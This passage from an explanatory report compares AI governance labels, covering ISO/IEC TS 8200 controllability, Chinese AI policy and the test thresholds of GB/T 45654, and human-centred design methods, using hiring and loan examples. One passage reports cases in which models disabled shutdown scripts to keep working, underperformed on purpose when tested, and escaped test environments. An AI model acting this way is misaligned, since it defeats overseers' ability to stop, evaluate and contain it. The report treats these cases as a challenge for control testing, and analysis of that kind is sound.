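The arrows cover all three kinds of trigger in the specification. The recruiter's instruction is external control, the failed bias check makes the program change state automatically, and the network failure is an outside event that forces a change.

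A real change of state can take time, although the drawing makes it look instant. The program may have to finish the CV it is reading, save its results and release memory. Some systems then need time to adjust. In the specification's example, an AI-driven car that speeds up meets more air resistance and has to adapt its stability settings before it reaches the new state. If a change of state fails, the developer can have the system return to its original state and try again, which takes extra time and power.

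Some effects can't be undone. Pausing the hiring program stops further rejections, but it doesn't recall emails already sent, and an applicant may have accepted another job by the time the hospital apologises. The specification warns of this mainly for fields such as manufacturing, where a machine may already have cut the material, but it also gives the hiring firm a good reason to hold rejections for a day before sending them.

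A program can also be in a safe state without working correctly, as when a lending program wrongly blocks a loan. A program that meets its specification can still cause harm. For example, if the hiring firm's written requirements don't cover women's shortlisting rates, its program could meet every requirement and shortlist hardly any women.

Whether "ranking" is a safe state, as the drawing labels it, depends on which consequences count as unwanted. Even "paused" could be unsafe for a hospital that urgently needs nurses. A system should aim for states that stakeholders find acceptable under a set of requirements. TS 8200 leaves those requirements for stakeholders to write, much as the AI Act and Microsoft leave thresholds to developers.

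### Handing over control, and what it costs

A transfer of control changes who or what can give instructions but does not itself give any. It consists of "disengagement", in which a controller releases a set of control points, and "engagement", in which a controller takes over a set of them, possibly with a confirmation.

Suppose monitoring software supervises the hiring program overnight and a recruiter takes over at eight in the morning. The recruiter may not know what the program did in the last hour, and the software may receive no signal that she is at her desk. If the software releases the pause function at eight and she arrives at half past, nobody is in control for 30 minutes. To prevent this, the software could keep the function until she confirms that she has taken over.

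ISO/IEC ask developers to design handovers that remove, minimise or mitigate such uncertainty. Ideally, a handover also stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupts both sides as little as possible. They don't define "reasonable", but they treat cost as something to estimate separately for each control and each handover. The cost of control includes the resources it uses and its effects on the outside world.

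Suppose a hiring program sends a rejection every ten seconds, and a recruiter needs ten minutes to understand a fault before she can act. Sixty applicants will receive a rejection before she intervenes. The firm could make the program pause automatically whenever it calls for help, which would protect those 60 applicants but delay everyone else's application. If it called for help 40 times a day, recruiters would probably start to resent it, and the firm might need a better dashboard more than another button.

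ISO/IEC considered cost from the start of the project, writing in the specification's statement of purpose that the cost of transferring control determines how effective controllability is in practice. A stop function that takes an expert two hours to use won't help much in an emergency.

### When the system keeps learning

In addition to its general requirements, TS 8200 has separate ones for controlling systems that continue to learn after release. A developer draws the system's states and tests its controls before release, but a system that keeps learning may later behave in ways that the drawing and tests did not cover.

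Suppose the hiring program updates itself every week from recruiters' choices. In January, its developers set it to pause automatically if women's shortlisting rate falls six percentage points below men's. By June, the program has learned to favour applicants without career breaks. Women's rate has dropped by only four points, so the pause never triggers, although many good applicants who took time off to raise children are no longer shortlisted.

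Being able to stop a program that keeps learning is not enough, because it would behave the same way when restarted. The hospital would also need a way to freeze the learning, return to an earlier version and find out which week's update caused the problem. These are extra control points that a program with a fixed model might not need, and the firm would have to keep testing them as the model changes.

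### Testing the controls

A developer who follows the specification also tests whether control works. The specification separates verification from validation, and its two annexes give examples of the documents each task should produce. In engineering generally, verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose in real use.

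Verification includes functional and non-functional tests. In a functional test of the hiring program, a developer might press the pause button in each of the program's states and check that the ranking stops. A non-functional test might measure how long this takes when the program is reading 5,000 CVs at once. If the ranking stops every time, within two seconds, the control has passed.

To validate the control, the firm could give 20 recruiters a copy of the program with a hidden fault, such as misreading foreign nursing qualifications. If only three of them notice the fault and press the button, the control has failed at its purpose even though the button works, and more tests of the button alone would not reveal this.

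The specification also covers retrospective validation, which in other industries means using past records to judge a product already in use. The logs that European law will require could help, since a record of overrides and pauses would show how often recruiters intervened and how soon after the first sign of trouble.

This testing is the most distinctive part of controllable AI. A team following version 2 of Microsoft's Standard also has to plan how to roll a system back, and the AI Act requires a design that people can oversee. But TS 8200 gives more detail on how intervention works, including who holds each control at a given moment and what happens during a handover.

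### The controller can be a machine

ISO/IEC define a controller as a human "or another external agent", so AI can be "controllable" without a person in control. They say their document does not presuppose who or what is in charge. One of its diagrams shows a controller as a human figure, with a note underneath that the controller isn't necessarily human.

Suppose the hiring firm installs monitoring software that compares shortlisting rates every hour and pauses the ranking when the gap gets too large. The software can observe the program's state, and the program carries out the software's instructions. This meets both conditions for controllability, even if nobody at the hospital finds out about the pauses.

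The external agent can also be part of the controllable system itself. ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI task and one that makes control possible, and the second counts as the external agent. The same firm could build both and sell them as one product. The controller may also use machine learning, since the specification mentions reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a way to work out the control logic. The hospital would then have one AI system controlling another, and would still need to ask who can stop the controller.

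Machine control is often sensible because software can check every shortlist at any hour and reacts faster than a tired recruiter. But a system controlled by software can be controllable without being under human control. ISO/IEC rightly call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, because a person can't oversee a system without working controls. Those controls don't guarantee oversight, though, since people may never use them.

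Another ISO standard uses the word in nearly the opposite way. ISO 26262, on car safety, defines controllability as the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, and grades hazards from C0 to C3 by how likely the driver is to succeed. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this measure can't apply directly to a fully self-driving car, because no human drives it. It proposes adding "transferability", the car's own ability to deal with a hazard without human help. A carmaker following both ISO documents would therefore have to check which meaning of "controllable" a customer intends.

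### Controlling what nobody can fully explain

ISO/IEC particularly recommend controllability for AI systems whose underlying techniques can't provide full explanations or verifiable behaviour. Their earlier statement of purpose cites the lack of full explanation, as in deep neural networks, as a reason for the project. "Controllable" therefore has a different emphasis from the transparency duties under the other labels. For example, a recruiter can pause a program that has ranked all the night-shift nurses last without first knowing why it did so.

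Controllable AI is attractive because engineers can't fully explain what a large model does, and stopping one is usually easier than explaining it. But the first condition still requires the system to show its state. According to the specification, developers can't determine every possible output of a deep learning model in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Developers are supposed to check that the list of states is complete, but they can never fully confirm this for a deep learning model.

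The specification also classifies uncertain states as unsafe. If unidentified states count as uncertain, which seems a natural reading, a developer can never rule out that a deep learning system will enter an unsafe state.

In practice, developers can avoid much of this problem by defining states for the software around the model. "Ranking" and "paused" are easy to tell apart, whatever is happening inside the model. But a lot can go wrong within one state. If the model starts to mark down applicants from a particular town, the dashboard will still show "ranking". The pause button is only as useful as the checks used to decide when to press it. Designing those checks takes some understanding of how the model might fail, so control can only partly compensate for a missing explanation.

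### What "controllable" means in Chinese policy

Chinese officials use the word *kekong*, "controllable", more loosely than engineers do. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's specialist forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, calls it a consistent theme of Chinese AI policy whose meaning varies widely. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

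Each of these meanings would require different work from the developer of a chatbot for job seekers. Political control would require filtering what the chatbot writes about the government, and cybersecurity would require keeping attackers from taking it over. A preference for domestic technology might lead the developer to replace American chips with Chinese ones, which would not help anyone stop the chatbot in an emergency. A chatbot that runs on American chips and has a well-tested stop function could satisfy TS 8200 and still not be "controllable" in this last sense.

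Arcesati thinks the newer element in Xi's speech is the explicit reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*). It was Xi's first known mention of this risk for AI specifically. She doubts that it reflects the same concern as Western debates about superintelligence, because an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

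### From "responsible" to "preventing loss of control"

The official wording has changed over the years, though less neatly than the documents' titles suggest. In June 2019 a national expert committee on AI governance published principles subtitled "Developing Responsible AI". The Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for New Generation AI"), lists "safe and controllable" as one of eight principles under that heading, alongside others such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility.

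In September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms for AI. One of their six basic requirements was that AI should be "controllable and trustworthy", which included people's right to stop an AI system at any time. Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk from CAICT, a state research academy.

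TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in September 2024. The framework treated loss of control as a future possibility. It did not rule out that AI might one day obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

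Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and added a principle on "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the researcher Wang Yingchun, who saw a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Version 2.0 also added a category for wider social risks, such as job losses. It introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, and reorganised its advice around the stages of a system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

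The passages on control that *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) picks out are the most concrete for a developer. An AI system should have a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

An engineer could describe a circuit breaker in TS 8200's terms as an automatic change to a safe state, and one-click control as a control point that takes very little effort to use. But the two documents differ on who must be in charge. Under TS 8200, monitoring software could be the hiring program's only controller, while the Chinese framework would require a person to have the final say. The framework again puts this requirement under a different label, in an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for *Trustworthy* AI".

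Framework 2.0 is not binding. Its successor, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the principle on loss of control and adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It also treats part of the danger as having already happened, and a boxed passage describes reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose after detecting that they were being tested, and some broke out of test environments into real systems.

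These cases are awkward for TS 8200 too. Its examples of why a system might be out of control are a broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources and security problems, but the list is open-ended, so a disabled shutdown script could fit. However, a developer who tests the pause button under normal conditions wouldn't discover that a model disables it when stopping would prevent the model from finishing a task. To find that out, the developer would have to tell the model to stop while it has an unfinished task and a reason to continue.

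Rules for agents are becoming more specific. Under joint guidelines from China's internet regulator in May 2026, The Straits Times reports, developers must strengthen their ability to detect and stop misconduct by agents and to put things right afterwards. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The engineering required is close to that in the international specification, but improvement is hard to test without a measure of how good the ability should be.

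Chinese institutions seem to have added newer labels without dropping the older one, "responsible AI". The January 2026 safety report from CAICT, a state academy, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, has "Developing Responsible AI" on its cover, the phrase the expert committee used in 2019.

### What Chinese providers actually test

A national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the clearest numbers in Chinese AI policy. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its title mentions safety but none of the four labels. The standard mainly concerns services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and supports the official process for filing and registering them. The full text is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

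The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting violence. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

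To prepare for testing, a provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the political group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and updates them every month. The tests then have fixed sizes and pass marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
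|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions, checked by people and by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | it refuses at least 95% |
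| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | it refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% figure is a requirement in the main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods. A provider must also reject any training data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

A chatbot fails if it declines more than 15 out of 300 questions that it should answer. This limit prevents it from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health, with at least 20 on each.

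The Chinese standard is much easier to audit in this respect because an assessor can count answers against these pass marks. Neither Microsoft's Standard nor the European drafts give any like them. But an overall pass mark can hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination, a chatbot could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5%, provided it made no other mistakes. Checking answers for discriminatory content also doesn't show how often a program shortlists men compared with women, and a program can discriminate in shortlisting without writing an offensive sentence.

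The standard includes some duties that an engineer would recognise as control. Providers must monitor what users type, watch for attacks, and have emergency measures for the model. They must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and tell users that repeatedly entering illegal content will lead to measures such as suspension. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on what they type, within four clicks if the option is in a menu. But the standard has no test of how quickly someone can stop the model, who takes over from it, or whether it shuts down when instructed.

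It therefore tests control over content far more thoroughly than control over the system. This fits Sheehan and Singer's observation that politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They expect content to remain the priority even as officials pay more attention to loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes China's current requirements for foundation models as modest.

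In its introduction, CSET also questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat its internal safety assessment after each important update, so it would have a strong incentive to decide that an update wasn't important.

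## What does human-centred AI require of a developer?

Human-centred design starts with how easy a product is to use, which is also the subject of China's rule that chatbot users must be able to opt out of training within four clicks. In design research, "human-centred" describes a method in which developers study the people who will use a system, build prototypes, test them with those people and revise. Governments mostly use the label for the aim that AI should serve people and respect their dignity and rights. A firm can endorse that aim without ever watching anyone use its product, and even a firm that follows the method can fail to achieve it.

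### The design method

Human-centred design is older than the term "human-centred AI". ISO (1999) set out the method in a standard that ISO 9241-210 later replaced. The current edition, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2019), covers computer-based systems in general, from vending machines to automated banking. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025.

The standard describes human-centred design as an approach that aims to make systems more usable. Usability is the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. A hiring program's usability therefore depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting. It may work well for a recruiter at a desk and badly for a ward manager who opens it on a phone between patients.

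The work consists of four activities:

| Activity | Typical output | Example from the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the context of use | profiles of user groups, descriptions of how they work now | recruiters read 200 applications between phone calls; ward managers see only the shortlist |
| Specify the user requirements | a list of needs, and requirements that follow from them | a recruiter can find out within 30 seconds why an applicant ranked low |
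| Produce design solutions | scenarios, rough sketches, working prototypes | a paper sketch of the ranking screen, then a version that recruiters can click through |
| Evaluate the designs | usability tests, surveys, long-term monitoring | eight recruiters try the prototype on old applications |

*ISO Requirements for Human-Centred Design* (Wolters, 2015) gives three questions about the context of use: who will use the system, what tasks they will do with it, and in what environment.

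The team repeats the activities as it learns more. Suppose five of the eight recruiters think a "match score" of 82 means the applicant has an 82% chance of doing well in the job. The score actually measures how closely the CV fits the job description. The team replaces it with a list of the requirements each applicant meets, then tests the new screen with other recruiters. The model hasn't changed, and testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

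ISO also says that users should take part throughout the process, for example by helping with the design or trying out solutions, and that the team should include people with different skills. But the standard is voluntary, and it leaves the team to choose the 30-second target. Firms that want to claim conformance can use a checklist in an annex. The standard doesn't cover health or safety in detail, so conformance doesn't show that a product is safe.

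ISO's 1999 standard included a principle on the appropriate allocation of functions between users and technology, that is, which tasks people should keep. The current edition's six principles don't include it. This matters for AI because a team could probably follow all six without reconsidering whether software should do a task at all. For a hospital, whether software should rank applicants is a bigger decision than how the ranking looks on a screen.

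### Eighteen guidelines for AI products

AI products are harder to make usable because they may respond differently to the same input after an update, or behave differently for two users. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) wrote 18 design guidelines for such products in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, whose product rules use the label "responsible". But Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), in an article of the same title for a wider audience, present the guidelines as best practices for "human-centered AI design".

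The researchers began with 168 recommendations from industry, articles and academic papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped the ones that were too vague, too specific or not particular to AI. "Build trust", for example, was too vague to design for directly. They wanted short rules that a designer could check by looking at a product.

Three of the guidelines show how this works in the hiring program:

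- **Make clear how well the system can do what it can do (guideline 2).** One person testing a navigation app complained that it gave no indication of how accurate its arrival times were. The hiring program could warn recruiters that it misreads about one in twelve foreign nursing qualifications, if that is what its tests show. Recruiters would then know which CVs to check themselves.
- **Scope services when in doubt (guideline 10).** A phone keyboard that is unsure of the next word can offer three or four suggestions instead of inserting one. If the hiring program can't read a CV properly, it could put the applicant in a separate group for a person to review, rather than guess a rank.
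- **Make clear why the system did what it did (guideline 11).** Another tester found that a navigation app recommended the "best route" without giving its criteria. The hiring program could show that it ranked someone 40th because it found no intensive-care experience. A recruiter who sees two years of it on the second page of the CV can then correct the mistake.

All three would take substantial work, some of it beyond the interface. The warning about foreign qualifications is possible only if someone has measured the error rate, which the team might already have done to satisfy Microsoft's "responsible" Standard or the AI Act's accuracy requirements. Under the guidelines, the person at the screen should also see the result in a form she can use.

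Amershi and colleagues tested the guidelines with 49 design practitioners, who looked for examples in 20 popular products such as music recommenders, voice assistants and email services. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 judgements: 313 that a product followed a guideline, 277 that it violated one, 89 that were neutral, and 106 that the guideline didn't apply. Guideline 11, on explanations, was among the most often violated, although researchers had published a great deal on how to explain AI.

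The study is good evidence that designers can apply the guidelines to many kinds of product. It is much weaker evidence that following them makes products better for users, because the researchers didn't compare products before and after a team followed them. The participants were also specialists, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company.

The testers had the most trouble with the guidelines on social norms and bias. One thought a navigation app couldn't be biased unless users were "biased against fastest route". Another noticed that an app in the same category had no setting for walking speed and was designed as if everyone were healthy. A team that wants to find such problems needs to choose testers who differ from one another.

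### Can people keep control of a highly automated system?

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, offers the best-known theory of human-centred AI. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects to a ten-level scale from 1978 that still influences designers. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On a scale like this, every increase in automation takes some control away from people.

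Shneiderman argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a lot of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, but the user still chooses the picture, sees it in advance and can tap the screen to move the focus. Pain medication after surgery is a more serious example, with a possible design for each combination:

| | Low automation | High automation |
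|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | the patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes | the patient squeezes a trigger, the device works out a safe dose and explains the limits, and a hospital control centre monitors it |
| **Low human control** | a drip delivers a fixed amount | the device chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

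A basic weakness of the device with high automation and low control is that its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets the patient supply that information. The strongest part of the argument is that, in cases like this, human control can improve the automation as well as restrain it.

Shneiderman doesn't recommend high human control everywhere. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, so people control it through careful design, testing and monitoring. Too much human control can also be dangerous, which is why some cars won't start if the driver has been drinking. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the same diagram to human control of AI, but is stricter. It treats the whole region of high autonomy and low human control as a problem, and gives the example of trading software that can destabilise a market before anyone reacts. An airbag seems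 to be a counterexample, unless control through design and testing counts as human control.

Following the framework, the hiring program's developer might let recruiters set the criteria, preview their effect on the ranking, and undo a change. Shneiderman favours fast, reversible actions with clear feedback. A recruiter might lower the weight given to continuous employment and immediately see which nurses move up. She would have more control than someone reading 200 CVs by hand with no time to reconsider the criteria, and the program would still do most of the reading.

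But a recruiter with all these controls may still accept the program's first ranking every time. This could be due to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, or she may just be busy. Shneiderman acknowledges that people find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act, and that they can lose skills they need when the automation fails. He also called for research to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, which were lacking at the time. Without such measures, a firm can place its product in the "high control" corner of the diagram just because its screen has many buttons.

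Researchers also disagree about the machine's role. Shneiderman rejects computers as teammates and wants them to remain tools. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI may be both a tool and a collaborator, provided people lead and keep the final authority. Designers who follow either view would call their product human-centred, but one who follows Shneiderman might give the recruiter a set of filters, while one who follows Xu might build an assistant that infers what she is looking for and proposes candidates.

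Shneiderman's stated goal is a system that is "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". Reliability requires audit trails and tests for bias, safety requires managers who encourage staff to report problems, and trustworthiness requires independent oversight. A developer who adopts this human-centred framework in full would therefore do much of the work described in the European and American documents on trustworthy AI.

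### User controllability and the functions behind it

Another international standard, ISO/IEC 25059, shows an overlap between human-centred and controllable AI. Published in 2023, it is a quality model, a structured list of qualities that developers can use to specify or evaluate an AI system. Its usability category includes "user controllability", which is how well a user can intervene in the system's functioning in good time.

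The controllability specification, TS 8200, deals mainly with the functions behind the interface, such as the system's states and who holds control of it. A product can have a sound control function but poor user controllability, as when the hiring program's pause function works perfectly but sits four menus deep. It can also have a control that is very easy to use but ineffective, such as a large red button that freezes the recruiter's screen while the program keeps sending rejections.

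A developer needs both, and different people would normally do the work. Designers would watch recruiters look for the button, while engineers would check that pressing it stops the program in every state. ISO/IEC 25059 also puts stopping an AI system under two headings, because it has a separate quality under security called "intervenability", which concerns an operator's ability to step in and prevent harm.

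### Dozens of definitions

The ISO method is fairly clear, but "human-centred AI" as a whole is not. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped the large body of peer-reviewed research that uses the term or a close variant. They found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to design and evaluate human-centred AI. They also identified interaction with AI and ethical AI as emerging areas.

Newer reviews haven't narrowed the meaning much. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 definitions from academic papers, international organisations, company websites and educational videos, and reduced them to 26 attributes. One is "human-centric design", so the explanation is partly circular. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* refers to human needs, values and well-being, which could cover nearly any demand on a developer.

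Some versions of human-centred AI would lead developers in opposite directions. "Empathy" is another of the 26 attributes and includes responding supportively to users' emotions. But Shneiderman questions IBM's suggestion that a system should "form a full emotional bond" with its user, and Microsoft's newer rules require boundaries against emotional entanglement. The developer of a chatbot for job seekers could make it warmer or more businesslike and call it human-centred either way.

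In its loosest use, the label "human-centred" only describes a system's subject matter. *Trustworthy and Responsible AI for Human-Centric Autonomous Decision-Making Systems* (Dehghani, Dibaji and colleagues, 2024) uses "human-centric" for fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and self-driving cars. A hiring program would be human-centric in this sense even if it treated applicants badly, because it makes decisions about people.

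Baeza-Yates, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) combine two of the labels in their title, *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, and note that research communities may use different terms for similar topics. This supports the view that the labels name the same work, at least when researchers use them for broad ethical goals. The view is weaker when "human-centred" refers to the design method, because a team could do a lot of work on fairness and accountability without ever testing a prototype with a user.

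### What Japan asks of developers

In policy documents, what human-centred AI requires of a developer depends heavily on the country. Japan's 2019 principles left developers to draw up their own rules. Two Japanese ministries went further in April 2024 with the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which they have since updated. The guidelines are for firms that develop AI, provide it in products and services, or use it in their business.

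The guidelines have ten common principles, starting with "human-centric". Under that heading, firms should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, avoid manipulating people's decisions and emotions, and take measures against disinformation. They should also support users and consider diversity, inclusion and sustainability. Safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability have their own headings.

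User support comes closest to the design tradition. For the hiring program, it could mean sensible default settings, choices that recruiters can understand, and a way to deal with errors. The guidelines are voluntary, but a developer who follows their warning against manipulation could check, for example, whether the screen pressures recruiters to accept the top five names.

Japan's AI law adds little for an individual developer. Parliament passed it in May 2025, mainly to promote AI research and use. Under the law, businesses should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government measures. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give the firms involved guidance or advice, but the law has no fines for firms that build AI without regard to people's needs. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and employment, apply to a hiring program whether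 or not anyone calls it human-centric.

### What "human-centric" adds to the AI Act

The AI Act mentions "human-centric" AI in its first article, and its recitals describe AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. But no article requires a provider to make its system human-centric, so an authority could fine the hiring firm only for breaching one of the Act's specific duties.

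The wording could still affect how a court interprets those duties, though it would not add new ones. If a provider and an authority disagreed about whether an oversight measure was adequate, a judge might consider the law's purpose and choose the interpretation that better protects people.

Some of the listed duties do resemble human-centred design. When a provider reduces risks, Article 9 requires it to consider the knowledge, experience and training expected of the deployer, and the context in which people will probably use the system. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand. Article 14 requires suitable interface tools for human oversight, and a design that helps the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias.

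A provider could use the ISO method to meet these duties. If it watched recruiters at three hospitals, it would learn more about their training and working conditions than by guessing. But the Act doesn't require those visits, and the provider could instead describe the typical recruiter without visiting any hospital.

### Who has to be asked, and who only has to be told?

A duty to consult people would be a clear addition, because neither a better model nor a better screen can replace it. EU law contains several rules in this area, but most of them concern information and few of them fall on the developer:

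| Rule | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | employers that use a high-risk system at work | tell workers and their representatives before they start using it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | deployers of most listed high-risk systems that make or support decisions about people | tell those people about the system |
| AI Act, Article 27 | public bodies and some private deployers | assess the effects on fundamental rights; a recital suggests involving affected groups |
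| AI Act, Article 95 | firms that choose to join a code of conduct | may commit to involving stakeholders in design |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 35 | whoever decides why and how to process personal data, if the risk is high | seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate" |
| EU and national employment law | employers | inform worker representatives and, in some cases, consult them |

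In the hiring example, nearly all of these duties belong to the hospital. It may have to tell applicants that it uses the program and discuss the program with staff representatives. The software firm could sell the program without speaking to any recruiters or nurses. By the time the hospital consults anyone, the firm has chosen the training data and designed the ranking, so staff can object to the purchase but can't easily change the product.

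The most explicit requests for participation come from voluntary documents on trustworthy AI, such as the EU expert group's guidelines. The American risk management framework also includes collecting feedback from people outside the development team and giving affected communities a way to report problems and appeal. A developer who looked only for the label "human-centric" would miss these requests.

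### The people who never see the screen

The lack of consultation strengthens an objection to the design tradition. Suppose the hiring firm follows ISO 9241-210 carefully, and recruiters love the result because they can produce a shortlist in ten minutes. A nurse with a career break ranks 180th and never hears why. She doesn't use the program, so a usability test with recruiters wouldn't reveal her difficulties. The product could be excellent for recruiters partly because it makes rejecting her so easy.

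Amershi and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that a system could follow every guideline and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods. Their guidelines would help the recruiter correct a wrong ranking, but only if she opens the nurse's file, and she has little reason to open a file ranked 180th.

ISO 9241-210 offers a partial defence. ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to emphasise effects on people who aren't typical users. Under the standard, teams should identify everyone a product could affect, directly or indirectly, which plainly includes job applicants. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), a review of definitions, likewise emphasises understanding the people affected as well as those involved.

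However, the ISO method gives users a much larger part than it gives other people. Its principles call for involving users throughout and evaluating the system from their perspective. A team could list applicants as stakeholders on the first day, write down what it thinks they need, and test every prototype with recruiters. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes a later report, from 2020, by the ergonomics committee behind the standard. That report, on robots and intelligent systems, also covers people who don't knowingly use a system, because it includes software that adapts to people without their active input. It identifies ethical issues for developers to consider but does not set requirements.

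Participatory design requires more of a developer. It developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could influence the computer systems their employers were introducing. Its supporters argue that people who live with a system's effects know things that designers don't, and should have a say even when the designers are well informed. On this view, developers should involve applicants in the decisions rather than only study them.

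The hiring firm could invite 15 people whom hospitals had recently rejected. They might point out that the program treats "agency nurse" as a series of short, unstable jobs, and correcting this would improve the model. They might also ask for a page where applicants can check what the program extracted from their CVs before it ranks them, which would make applicants users of the program too.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried a more ambitious approach in *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project with a Pittsburgh charity that redistributes surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of how they thought the charity should allocate donations. Each model's output then counted as a vote on where a donation should go. This gave even people who would never operate the software influence over the allocation rule itself.

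The food charity's approach would be harder to copy for hiring. Everyone involved with the charity wanted the food to reach people who needed it, even if they disagreed about priorities. Job applicants compete, and each has a reason to favour criteria that suit their own CV. The hospital also has to protect patients, so it can't let applicants vote away a required qualification. More realistically, it might give applicants' representatives influence over how the program handles career breaks, explanations and appeals, while keeping control of clinical requirements.

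Some critics doubt that better participation is enough. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) argues that writing on human-centred AI tends to present empowerment as something people receive from above, after they have lost the power to refuse. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that the field should pay more attention to the political side of human life. For example, a nurse might want human recruiters to read her application, but a workshop on improving the ranking screen wouldn't give her that choice.

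Participatory designers can reply that their tradition began with this problem, which is why its founders worked with unions as well as individual users. A union can negotiate an agreement and hold the employer to it. The rejected applicants in the firm's workshop have no such organisation, and many will never apply to that hospital again. If they ask for a human reader and the firm declines, they can't force it to provide one.

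## What changes when one system is built under all four labels?

Whether a person reviews a rejected loan application depends partly on which instrument the developer followed. Suppose a software firm builds a program that scores applications for personal loans from 0 to 100, based on each applicant's income, debts and payment history. A bank buys the program and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 40. Loan officers decide the other cases and can see the score when they do.

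The firm could take its rules from one instrument for each label:

- trustworthy: the AI Act with its draft European standards
- responsible: version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which the firm would copy as its own policy
- controllable: ISO/IEC TS 8200
- human-centred: ISO 9241-210, together with the 18 guidelines that Amershi and colleagues wrote for AI products

Annex III of the Act lists programs that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so the loan program is a high-risk system. If the firm sold it only for loans to companies, that entry wouldn't apply, and the firm would avoid most of the Act's duties even though the code would be almost the same. Microsoft's goal on fair allocation covers finance in general, and the two ISO documents don't depend on a list of uses.

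### Fourteen pieces of work

The table lists fourteen pieces of work, with the clause that covers each one. "Required" means a firm following the instrument has to do the work, even if nobody can enforce it. "Recommended" includes advice and design guidance. Codes such as A1 refer to Microsoft's goals, and codes such as G2 refer to Amershi's guidelines. For ISO 9241-210, the table gives the name of the design activity.

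The tally is this report's own. Several marks are judgement calls, and another reader of the same clauses could reasonably change them.

| Piece of work | AI Act and draft standards | Microsoft's Standard | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Human-centred design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
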